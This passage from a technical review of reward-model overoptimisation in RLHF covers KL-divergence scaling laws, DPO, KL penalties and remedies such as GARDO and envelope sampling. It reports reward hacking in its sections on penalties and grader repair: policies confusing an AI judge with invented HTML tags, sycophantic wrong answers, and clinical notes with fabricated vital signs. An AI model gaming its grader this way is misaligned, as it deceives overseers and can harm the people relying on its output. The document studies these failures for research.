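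The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no response is more likely than about one in 20 million. Long free-form answers probably meet that condition, but one-word answers don't.

### The same KL under different optimisers

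Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy. PPO updates the policy repeatedly, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Maximising a reward within a KL limit doesn't inherently require PPO's extra KL relative to best-of-n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain idealised conditions, best-of-n comes close to the exact solution of that problem. PPO's extra KL therefore probably comes from how training moves the policy, including changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor true quality.

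A KL threshold taken from one method can therefore be badly wrong for another. The "healthy range" of 3 to 10 nats in Roitman's guide contains the best-of-n peak in the example above, but a PPO run with the example's other coefficients would still be improving at 10 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much optimisation different methods have done.

The proxy reward was a better basis than KL for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the evaluator's score against the proxy reward, the two curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first for the same true gain, but it later reached a higher peak.

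### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy reward model, true quality peaks higher and further from the reference policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so only β changed.

The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is very sensitive to β because α/β is in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats, while the best-of-n peak moves only from 4 to 4.9. A threshold measured with one reward model may therefore be far off for a slightly better one.

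That error reduces true quality less than it might seem, because the curve is nearly flat near its peak. If β is really 0.20 and a developer stops at 35 nats instead of 20, the policy keeps about 95% of its possible gain. So a rough estimate of where the peak lies may be enough, provided the developer knows which grader and method it applies to.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference comparisons used to train a proxy with 12 million parameters, and found that more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimisation. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the proxy's size.

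Even with the same amount of data, the way developers train the reward model affects when true quality stops rising. *APLOT* (2025) compares several training methods for 8-billion-parameter reward models, using 40,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling. With responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy, true quality levelled off or fell beyond 2 nats for several of the methods, which is equivalent to choosing the best of only about 19 responses. With the paper's own method, quality kept rising over the whole range, so a 2-nat limit would have stopped optimisation while it was still improving quality.

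The settings of the optimiser can matter too. Çağatan and Akgün saw stable training turn into overoptimisation when they raised the learning rate tenfold.

Policy size seemed to matter much less. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the evaluator's score peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same for both.

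In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using AI judges to compare pairs of each policy's latest responses. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the reference evaluator. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smaller policies at around step 460, near the end of the run.

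These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL, so the larger policy may have reached the same divergence sooner. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy had diverged less after the same number of steps, so it's unclear whether the two studies disagree.

Replacing the reward model during training should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who collects fresh comparisons and trains a new reward model k times, at equal intervals along the way. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

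R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far from the reference policy, at k² times the KL. In the example above, replacing the reward model once (k = 2) would move the peak from 20 to 80 nats. This prediction follows from the law, but Gao and colleagues did not test it.

### Methods without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same rise and fall in true quality for DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

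One study trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL regularisation for each training method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under weak regularisation, the models' win rate peaked after about a quarter of the data, then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy kept rising.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that quality rises and falls but can't show which law is right. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, so its standard error was up to about three percentage points.

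*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found a similar pattern on the same kind of task, using a reward model as the evaluator. Scores for existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL rose.

The decline probably has a different cause than in ordinary RLHF. DPO uses a response's change in log-probability since the start of training as its reward, and trains the model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher reward than the other. This constrains the responses in the dataset relative to one another, but does little to constrain responses outside it.

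Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains only two comparisons. One annotator preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. A policy that gives each of the first two responses half the time minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that always gives the third response, which no annotator has seen. In small simulated tasks, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

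Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' study. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL and showed overoptimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. The two findings may be compatible, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

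### How much divergence the data can support

None of these studies gives a rule for choosing a KL limit before training. Aouad and colleagues try to derive one from the number of preference comparisons, M. They prove that no policy with a KL budget of K can improve true quality by more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. They also prove that some policy can achieve a gain of the same order. The achievable gain therefore scales roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

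While the budget K is smaller than the logarithm of the data, log(pM), the possible gain grows in proportion to √K. This matches the early, roughly straight part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds log(pM), more divergence can't improve true quality further. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K near log(pM), or near log M if p is not too small. A lower budget wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

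With 100,000 comparisons, for example, ln M is 11.5. Raising the KL budget from 4 to 9 nats increases the achievable gain by half, but raising it from 12 to 20 adds nothing. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 nats to the recommended budget and about 3% to the achievable gain.

The formula levels off instead of falling because it describes the best policy within the budget, and that policy needn't use the whole budget. A policy that keeps maximising a flawed proxy can still get worse.

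To test how peak quality depends on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter evaluator. They increased M by adding prompts with 300 pairs each. For each proxy, they found the highest average quality that optimisation could reach on 128 new prompts. They fitted four possible relationships between that peak and M. The table gives R² for some of these fits, where 1 is perfect.

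| Proxy size | Preference labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies, but both forms fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. Under either form, returns to extra data diminish quickly.

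The advice about K has less support than the law for M, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The largest best-of-n test used 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats, while the natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, so the experiments couldn't reach the suggested budget for the largest dataset unless p is small. If p is 0.01, the budget falls to 8 nats, but a developer has no obvious way to measure p. The advice also concerns how K should grow with the data, which leaves a constant factor unspecified.

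Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They selected responses by best-of-n, or reweighted sampled responses to imitate the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Since PPO needs far more KL for the same gain, a KL budget suited to these simulated policies would probably stop a PPO run too early. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

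### Whether quality has to fall

Overoptimisation doesn't seem to be unavoidable in every case of RLHF, although Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it unavoidable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, in which the proxy reward is wrong by the same constant for every response. The proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so choosing the best of more responses can't lower the expected quality of the one chosen.

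The distance at which true quality peaks depends on where the grader's errors are. Suppose a response's quality equals its percentile under the grader, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. Expected quality is 0.45 for a single response, 0.62 for the best of 4, 0.39 for the best of 16 and 0.04 for the best of 64. Quality peaks at n = 4, where the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.64 nats. If only the top 1% are worthless, the peak moves to about n = 10, or 1.4 nats. A developer who knows only n and the formula for KL can't distinguish these two graders.

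*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves for true quality as distance from the reference policy increases under best-of-n and similar methods. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that the curve changes direction at most once, whatever the measure of true quality.

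The theorem is too broad as stated, because expected quality can change direction more than once. Suppose a response has a quality of 1 if its proxy reward is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Expected quality is then 0.09 for a single response, 0.70 for the best of 20, 0.10 for the best of 1,000 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000. The single turning point is guaranteed if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy reward rises. This may often be roughly true on average, but a developer can't take it for granted.

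The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts, and some individual prompts don't follow them. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which the evaluator scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. The evaluator was the measure of true quality, but it wrongly scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

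### Finding the peak in practice

KL tracks true quality most closely when the grader, the optimisation method, its settings and the range of prompts stay the same. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, policies at the same KL had about the same true quality even when the strength of the KL penalty differed. A developer who has measured the curve of true quality against KL for such a setup can use KL to estimate the true quality of a similar run.

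The laws don't remove the need to measure the curve, because estimating α and β requires scores from a reference evaluator.

The measurement takes fairly little compute with best-of-n, which requires no policy training. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method that uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the n at which expected true quality peaks. They tested it with 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When overoptimisation occurred, the method found a good stopping point. When the proxy and true quality conflicted from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all. The method needs true scores only once, but it gives a number of responses, which doesn't translate into a KL limit for PPO.

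A developer training with PPO could instead score some early checkpoints and extrapolate. Gao and colleagues tested both laws this way, fitting them at low KL and comparing the predictions with results at higher KL. Extrapolating is risky for reinforcement learning because a 10% error in β can shift the predicted peak from 20 to 35 nats. Scoring a few later checkpoints as well would be a sensible check.

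Sometimes an experiment ends before quality peaks. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of DPO's regularisation with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning. They measured quality with Elo ratings calculated from the reference evaluator's pairwise comparisons. The best rating rose from 357 under the strongest regularisation, at a KL of about 0.06, to 1,122 under the weakest, at about 0.89. Stories improved as divergence increased throughout that range, but Raychev and colleagues say the results don't establish a safe threshold.

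Readers may not prefer the checkpoint that the evaluator rates highest, either. In another of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line.

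## What a KL penalty does to exploitation

A KL penalty applies to exploitation and real improvement alike, so its effect on exploitation depends on how unusual the exploit is under the reference policy and how much the grader overrates it. In two experiments, the penalty did little, except that in one of them it ended training's effects sooner. In a third, it had a large benefit in some settings.

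### The reweighted optimum

The exact solution given earlier, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, follows from writing out the penalised objective for one prompt:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to one. Call their sum Z, and let p*(y) be the product divided by Z. Then

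J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when π equals p*, so p* is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar short proof. In the three-response example with β = 1, the best possible value is 1.494. The policy with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 reaches 1.453, and the 0.041 difference is its KL divergence from p*.

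He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, compare two outputs under this solution. Z cancels, which leaves

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the grader's scores alone determine which becomes more common. If the grader wrongly scores the worse response 0.2 points higher, then with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response 7.4 times as often as the better one.

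The reference policy counteracts the error only if it favours the better response strongly enough. If the grader scores the worse response one point higher, the better one remains more likely at β = 1 only if the reference policy gives it more than about 2.7 times as often. At β = 0.1 the required ratio is about 22,000. But if two responses earn the same score, the one that the reference policy rarely gives stays rare, even if it is better.

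*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior belief by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.1 is like counting one score as ten independent observations, so any error in the score also counts ten times.

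Dandapanthula and colleagues computed this optimum for a real language model. They asked Qwen3.8-27B trivia questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, and allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user. Because there were only two possible responses, they could read the reference probabilities from the model and calculate the best policy without training anything.

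| Penalty coefficient β | Wrong answers, 27-billion-parameter judge | Wrong answers, 9-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 45.0% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 92.0% |

The first column of results fits a judge that overrates the wrong answer by roughly 0.7 points on its scale from −1 to 1. The judge was sycophantic by design, so the percentages don't measure how common the problem is. They do show that a stronger penalty limits the damage without reversing it. Every finite β leaves the policy worse than it started as long as the judge scores the wrong answer higher than the right one.

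### Evidence that the penalty only slows training

These calculations describe the optimal policy, which real training may never reach. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO runs with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance from the reference policy, the true score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the true score level off earlier, which they compare to stopping the run early.

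Early stopping can still help a lot if it keeps the policy near its peak performance. But a developer could get the same result by training without a KL penalty and keeping an earlier checkpoint.

The penalty made exploitation worse in one respect. At a given KL, the penalised policies earned a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised ones, with no measurable gain in true score. That extra reward is exploitation, but the objective favours it. Because the penalty grows with each nat of KL, a policy does best by making the changes that earn the most proxy reward per nat. To a developer who watched only the reward and KL curves, the penalised run would look more efficient.

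Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. They also note that PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of reference KL. This indirect limit on KL seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested the KL penalty by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter AI judge that scored responses without reasoning. They used coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Exploitation, as measured by the gold-standard judge, was similar at all five settings.

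Liu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, but it is more discouraging. A penalty could halt the policy before quality fell far in the PPO experiment, but even the strongest penalty didn't prevent the fall in the judge experiment. The judge experiment reports the two judges' scores but not the policies' KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether the penalised policies had moved less.

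### Evidence that the penalty helps

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case where the KL penalty made a very large difference. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the same model family was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this score to a range of 0 to 2 and added small rewards for correct formatting.

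Without any constraint on the policy, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

A second arm added a KL penalty with β = 0.05, and a third replaced that penalty with gradient regularisation. The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the reward fastest, and its norm measures how steep that rise is. In the unrestrained run, the gradient norm increased as exploitation began. The researchers argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a slight change to a response changes its score a lot. They therefore subtract a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which steers training towards flatter regions. To do this, they move the weights a tiny step along the gradient, compute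 the gradient again and use the difference between the two gradients.

For comparison, they repeated all three arms with a rule that checked answers against the key. The table gives final accuracy on test problems.

| | 0.5B policy, AI judge | 1.5B policy, AI judge | 0.5B policy, answer key | 1.5B policy, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
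| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

With the larger policy and the AI judge, the penalty turned a near-total collapse into a clear improvement. The paper gives no spread for this result, so it may rest on one run per condition. With the smaller policy, the gain of 3.5 points is within the variation between runs, since the standard deviation over three runs was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it.

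The answer-key columns give a rough estimate of how the penalty affects accuracy when the grader is reliable. The penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by about 8 points and hardly changed the larger one's.

Gradient regularisation did better than the penalty in every column, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the researchers didn't tune β for these tasks and used a higher learning rate for the gradient-regularised runs, which had helped those runs. They also warn that gradient regularisation could steer a policy towards an exploit that happens to lie in a flat region. The comparison between the penalty and no restraint is fairer, because both used the same learning rate.

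The same paper has a second test that bears more directly on the early-stopping explanation. It used reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences over general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano also compared the policies' responses with reference responses. Every run, including those without a penalty, was stopped early based on the win rate during training.

| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
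|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points here, which it shouldn't have done if it were only another way to stop early. Part of that gain may be luck in selection, because the researchers reported the best of up to five values of β, while the runs without a penalty had no such setting to tune. Still, the gain was greatest with the largest policy, for which they tried only two values. This result is probably the best evidence that a penalty can improve the path of training as well as shorten it.

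### What separates the results

The experiments differ in what they hold constant when they compare a penalised policy with an unpenalised one.

| Experiment | Grader | β | Basis of comparison | Effect of adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | several values | Equal KL | No measurable change in true score |
| Liu and colleagues | 14B judge | 0.001 to 0.1 | Course of training | Similar exploitation |
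| GSM8K | 1.5B judge | 0.05 | End of training | 3.5 and 53.6 points more accurate |
| AlpacaFarm | Reward model | best of 2 to 5 values | Early-stopped checkpoint | Win rate 4.1 to 8.6 points higher |

The first and third rows are consistent with each other. A penalised policy has usually moved less from its starting point by the end of a run, so it may be at an earlier point on the same curve of quality against KL. If so, the GSM8K effect would be large at the end of training but disappear at equal KL. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't plot GSM8K accuracy against KL. It also can't explain the second row, where the penalty failed over the course of training, or the fourth, where both policies had early stopping.

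The size of β explains less than it might seem to. Liu and colleagues tested values up to 0.1, including the 0.05 used in the GSM8K runs. But the values aren't directly comparable, because they used standard GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation, while the GSM8K runs used a variant that doesn't.

If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of half a point, standard GRPO's penalty with a β of 0.05 is only 0.025 points per nat, on a judge's scale from 0 to 9. In the GSM8K runs, it is the full 0.05 points per nat on a scale from 0 to 2, which is nine times as strong relative to the scale. Standard GRPO's penalty also weakens, in reward points, as the policy's responses get more similar scores, which tends to happen late in training.

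The effect of the penalty probably also depends on the kind of exploit. If responses of a certain kind make up a share p of what the reference policy writes, moving entirely to that kind produces a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats. For flattery that already appears in one response in 20, that minimum is 3 nats, a penalty of 0.15 points at β = 0.05, which a small gain in score would outweigh. The penalty for strange text is much larger. If a 200-token response full of brackets and invented tags is 0.2 nats per token less likely than ordinary text, the total is 40 nats and the penalty is two points, as much as the entire reward for a correct answer.

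A penalty should therefore work best against exploits that look bizarre, like those in the GSM8K runs, and do little against the vague but fluent answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubric training. None of these experiments tests this directly. One direct test would be to plant a strange exploit and a fluent one in the same grader and compare how large a β it takes to suppress each.

How the penalty is applied can also weaken it. Liu and colleagues put it in the loss, and the GSM8K and AlpacaFarm runs used the same setup. When GRPO's usual KL estimator is used as a loss, it only weakly discourages responses that have become much more common, so the policy may move past the optimum given by the formula. But this can't be the main reason for the negative results, because Gao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward and still found no gain at equal KL.

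Training length is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps, long enough for most policies trained with direct judges to reach the maximum score. In a shorter run, a penalty that only delays exploitation could appear to prevent it. The GSM8K comparison would be more convincing if the penalised policy's accuracy had remained stable long after the unpenalised policy collapsed.

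### Penalising only the suspicious outputs

An ordinary penalty also slows the learning of real skills. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, to draw the right number of objects. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. Much of the gain that the penalty prevented was presumably real improvement.

The GARDO method applies the penalty only to images whose proxy reward looks suspicious. For each image in a batch, it calculates the share of the other images that the image beats under the proxy, then subtracts the average share it beats under two other reward models that are not used in the reward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image that ranks higher on the other models than on the proxy gets a negative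 score and is not penalised, since the concern is overrated images. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one from time to time, and gives more weight to good images that differ from others for the same prompt. He and colleagues tested it on two proxy rewards. One measures whether text in the image is legible and correct, and the other, GenEval, measures whether the image has the requested objects, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a separate model of human preferences that they did not use for training or for choosing which images to penalise.

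| | Text accuracy, trained on text | HPSv3, trained on text | GenEval, trained on GenEval | HPSv3, trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty with resets, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

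GARDO's selective penalty kept almost all of the proxy reward and recovered part of the quality that unpenalised training lost, and full GARDO recovered more. But the ordinary KL penalty gave the highest HPSv3 scores on both tasks, and full GARDO scored below the starting model when trained on GenEval. GARDO improves the tradeoff between proxy reward and HPSv3 but doesn't eliminate it.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right images. A coefficient of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 over the batch, less than half of the ordinary penalty's 0.01. A uniform penalty of 0.004 with the same resets might have done about as well, but the comparison doesn't include one. He and colleagues report results on several other quality measures, but two of those come from the models that select images for the penalty, so they are weaker evidence than HPSv3.

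Selection depends on the extra reward models making different errors from the proxy. Text accuracy and visual appeal differ enough that a blurred image with perfect lettering scores well on the first and poorly on the second. But two language reward models trained on similar preferences might both overrate a long, confident answer, and the method would then not penalise it.

### Repairing the grader where the optimum will go

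The formula for the optimum also suggests where a developer should look for the grader's errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues compare the policy trained on a flawed grader with the best one for the true reward. When the errors are small, their analysis implies that the loss in the penalised true objective is about

variance of the grader's error / (2β)

where the variance is over the optimised policy's responses. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and does no harm. If the grader instead overrates one kind of response by a point, the variance is about 0.001 while that kind makes up one response in 1,000, and 0.25 once optimisation has raised its share to half. The small-error formula is only a rough guide by then.

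Their method, envelope sampling, therefore looks for errors after a trial optimisation. The developer trains a policy against the flawed judge, then samples responses from the policy, giving extra weight to those to which the policy assigns lower probability. Experts label these responses, and the developer corrects the judge and restarts training from the original model.

In the trivia experiment at β = 0.25, the researchers compared 256 labels on responses drawn by envelope sampling with 256 on the original model's responses. The original model was usually right, so its responses seldom exposed the judge's error, and the optimised policy still gave wrong answers 33.5% of the time. With envelope sampling, the error rate was 2.1%, lower than before optimisation, which no choice of penalty could have achieved with the uncorrected judge.

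They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented measurements. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

The researchers labelled eight notes, had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions in response to the labels, and trained with DPO for 128 updates. They used GPT-5.6 Terra as the reference evaluator instead of physicians.

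| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained policies had the same KL regularisation (coefficient 0.1), so the difference comes from the judge. The study has no arm without regularisation, so it can't show how much the KL term contributed.

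Labelling ordinary samples from the trial policy, without the extra weighting, may often be enough. After 64 updates, three or more invented vital signs appeared in 1 of 192 notes with this simpler method, 4 with envelope sampling, and 29 when the labelled notes came from the original model. The weighting mattered in simulations where the judge overrated several rare responses by different amounts, because the trial policy concentrated on the most overrated one and its samples rarely revealed the others.

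## Exploitation at small divergence

If the reference policy never gives a certain response, a policy with finite KL from it can't give that response either, because any chance of doing so would make the divergence infinite. But language models assign some tiny probability to almost every text, so in practice it matters more how far KL lets a policy raise small probabilities. At 2 nats, a type of response that the reference policy gives one time in a billion can make up 11% of the policy's output.

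### The square-root bound

A small KL also limits how much the grader's average error can grow, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Let X be the grader's score minus the true quality, shifted so that it averages zero over the reference policy's responses. The proof of the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective showed that the objective never exceeds β ln Z. With X in place of the reward, this means that any policy at a divergence of K satisfies

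average of X ≤ βK + β ln E_ref[ exp(X/β) ]

for every positive β, where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Here β is only a number to choose, not a training setting.

Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The exact condition is that E_ref[exp(X/β)] is at most exp(σ²/(2β²)). The right-hand side is then at most βK + σ²/(2β), which is smallest at β = σ/√(2K). Both terms then equal half of σ√(2K), so

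average of X ≤ σ√(2K)

The average error can rise by at most 2σ at K = 2 and 4σ at K = 8. A policy can reach these limits. If the error is normal, shifting its whole distribution up by 2σ produces a KL divergence of exactly 2 nats.

A rise of 2σ is large. If errors are normally distributed, only 2.3% of the reference policy's responses are overrated by that much, and only about one in 32,000 is overrated by 4σ. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on gains in true quality has the same square-root form, so if error and quality vary equally, the average error can grow by as much as the largest possible gain in quality. The bound is even weaker for a judge with a fixed scale. In general, a fixed scale guarantees only that σ is at most half the range of possible errors, so the limit it gives at 2 nats is the whole range, which excludes no possible increase in error.

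Developers may also underestimate σ, because it can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a grader overrates one response in 1,000 by 10 points and scores the rest correctly. A policy at 2 nats can give overrated responses 39% of the time, which raises the average error by 3.85 points. Using the error's standard deviation of 0.32 as σ would limit the rise to 0.63 points. The bound holds only with a σ of at least about 2.7.

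### The cost of a common exploit

A policy that always uses an exploit found in 1% of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence from the reference of at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, by the ln(1/p) minimum given earlier. Over a 500-token response, this minimum averages about 0.009 nats per token.

Reference KL is also an average over prompts. If the exploit raises the reward on only 5% of prompts and the policy stays the same on the rest, the average is 0.23 nats.

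| Share of reference responses with the exploit | KL if the policy always uses it | Per token, 500 tokens | Average if it pays on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.009 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 0.35 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.028 | 0.69 |

Even the average in the last row is well below the "healthy range" of 3 to 10 nats in Roitman's guide, although the policy exploits the grader at every opportunity. The divergence is smaller still when a policy uses an exploit only some of the time. Raising the exploit's frequency from 1% to 50% adds 1.6 nats, about a third of what raising it to 100% adds.

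A developer could measure KL on each prompt instead of averaging it. The 5% of prompts would stand out at 4.6 nats if nothing else had changed. But real training also changes the policy's wording on ordinary prompts, which can easily add several nats and hide the difference.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The square-root bound assumes that huge errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without this assumption, a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

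Their result concerns heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. With such errors, for any average reward and any KL above zero, some policy earns more than that reward with less than that KL. This policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally gives a response with an extremely large error.

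Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², a Pareto distribution. An error above 1,000,000 then has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. A policy that raises this to 10⁻³ and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities gains at least 1,000 points of average reward, since one response in 1,000 now earns more than a million. Its divergence is

0.001 · ln(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

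The same gain costs even less with larger and rarer errors.

| Size of error | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 13.8 |
| above 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| above 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.02 |
| above 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 |

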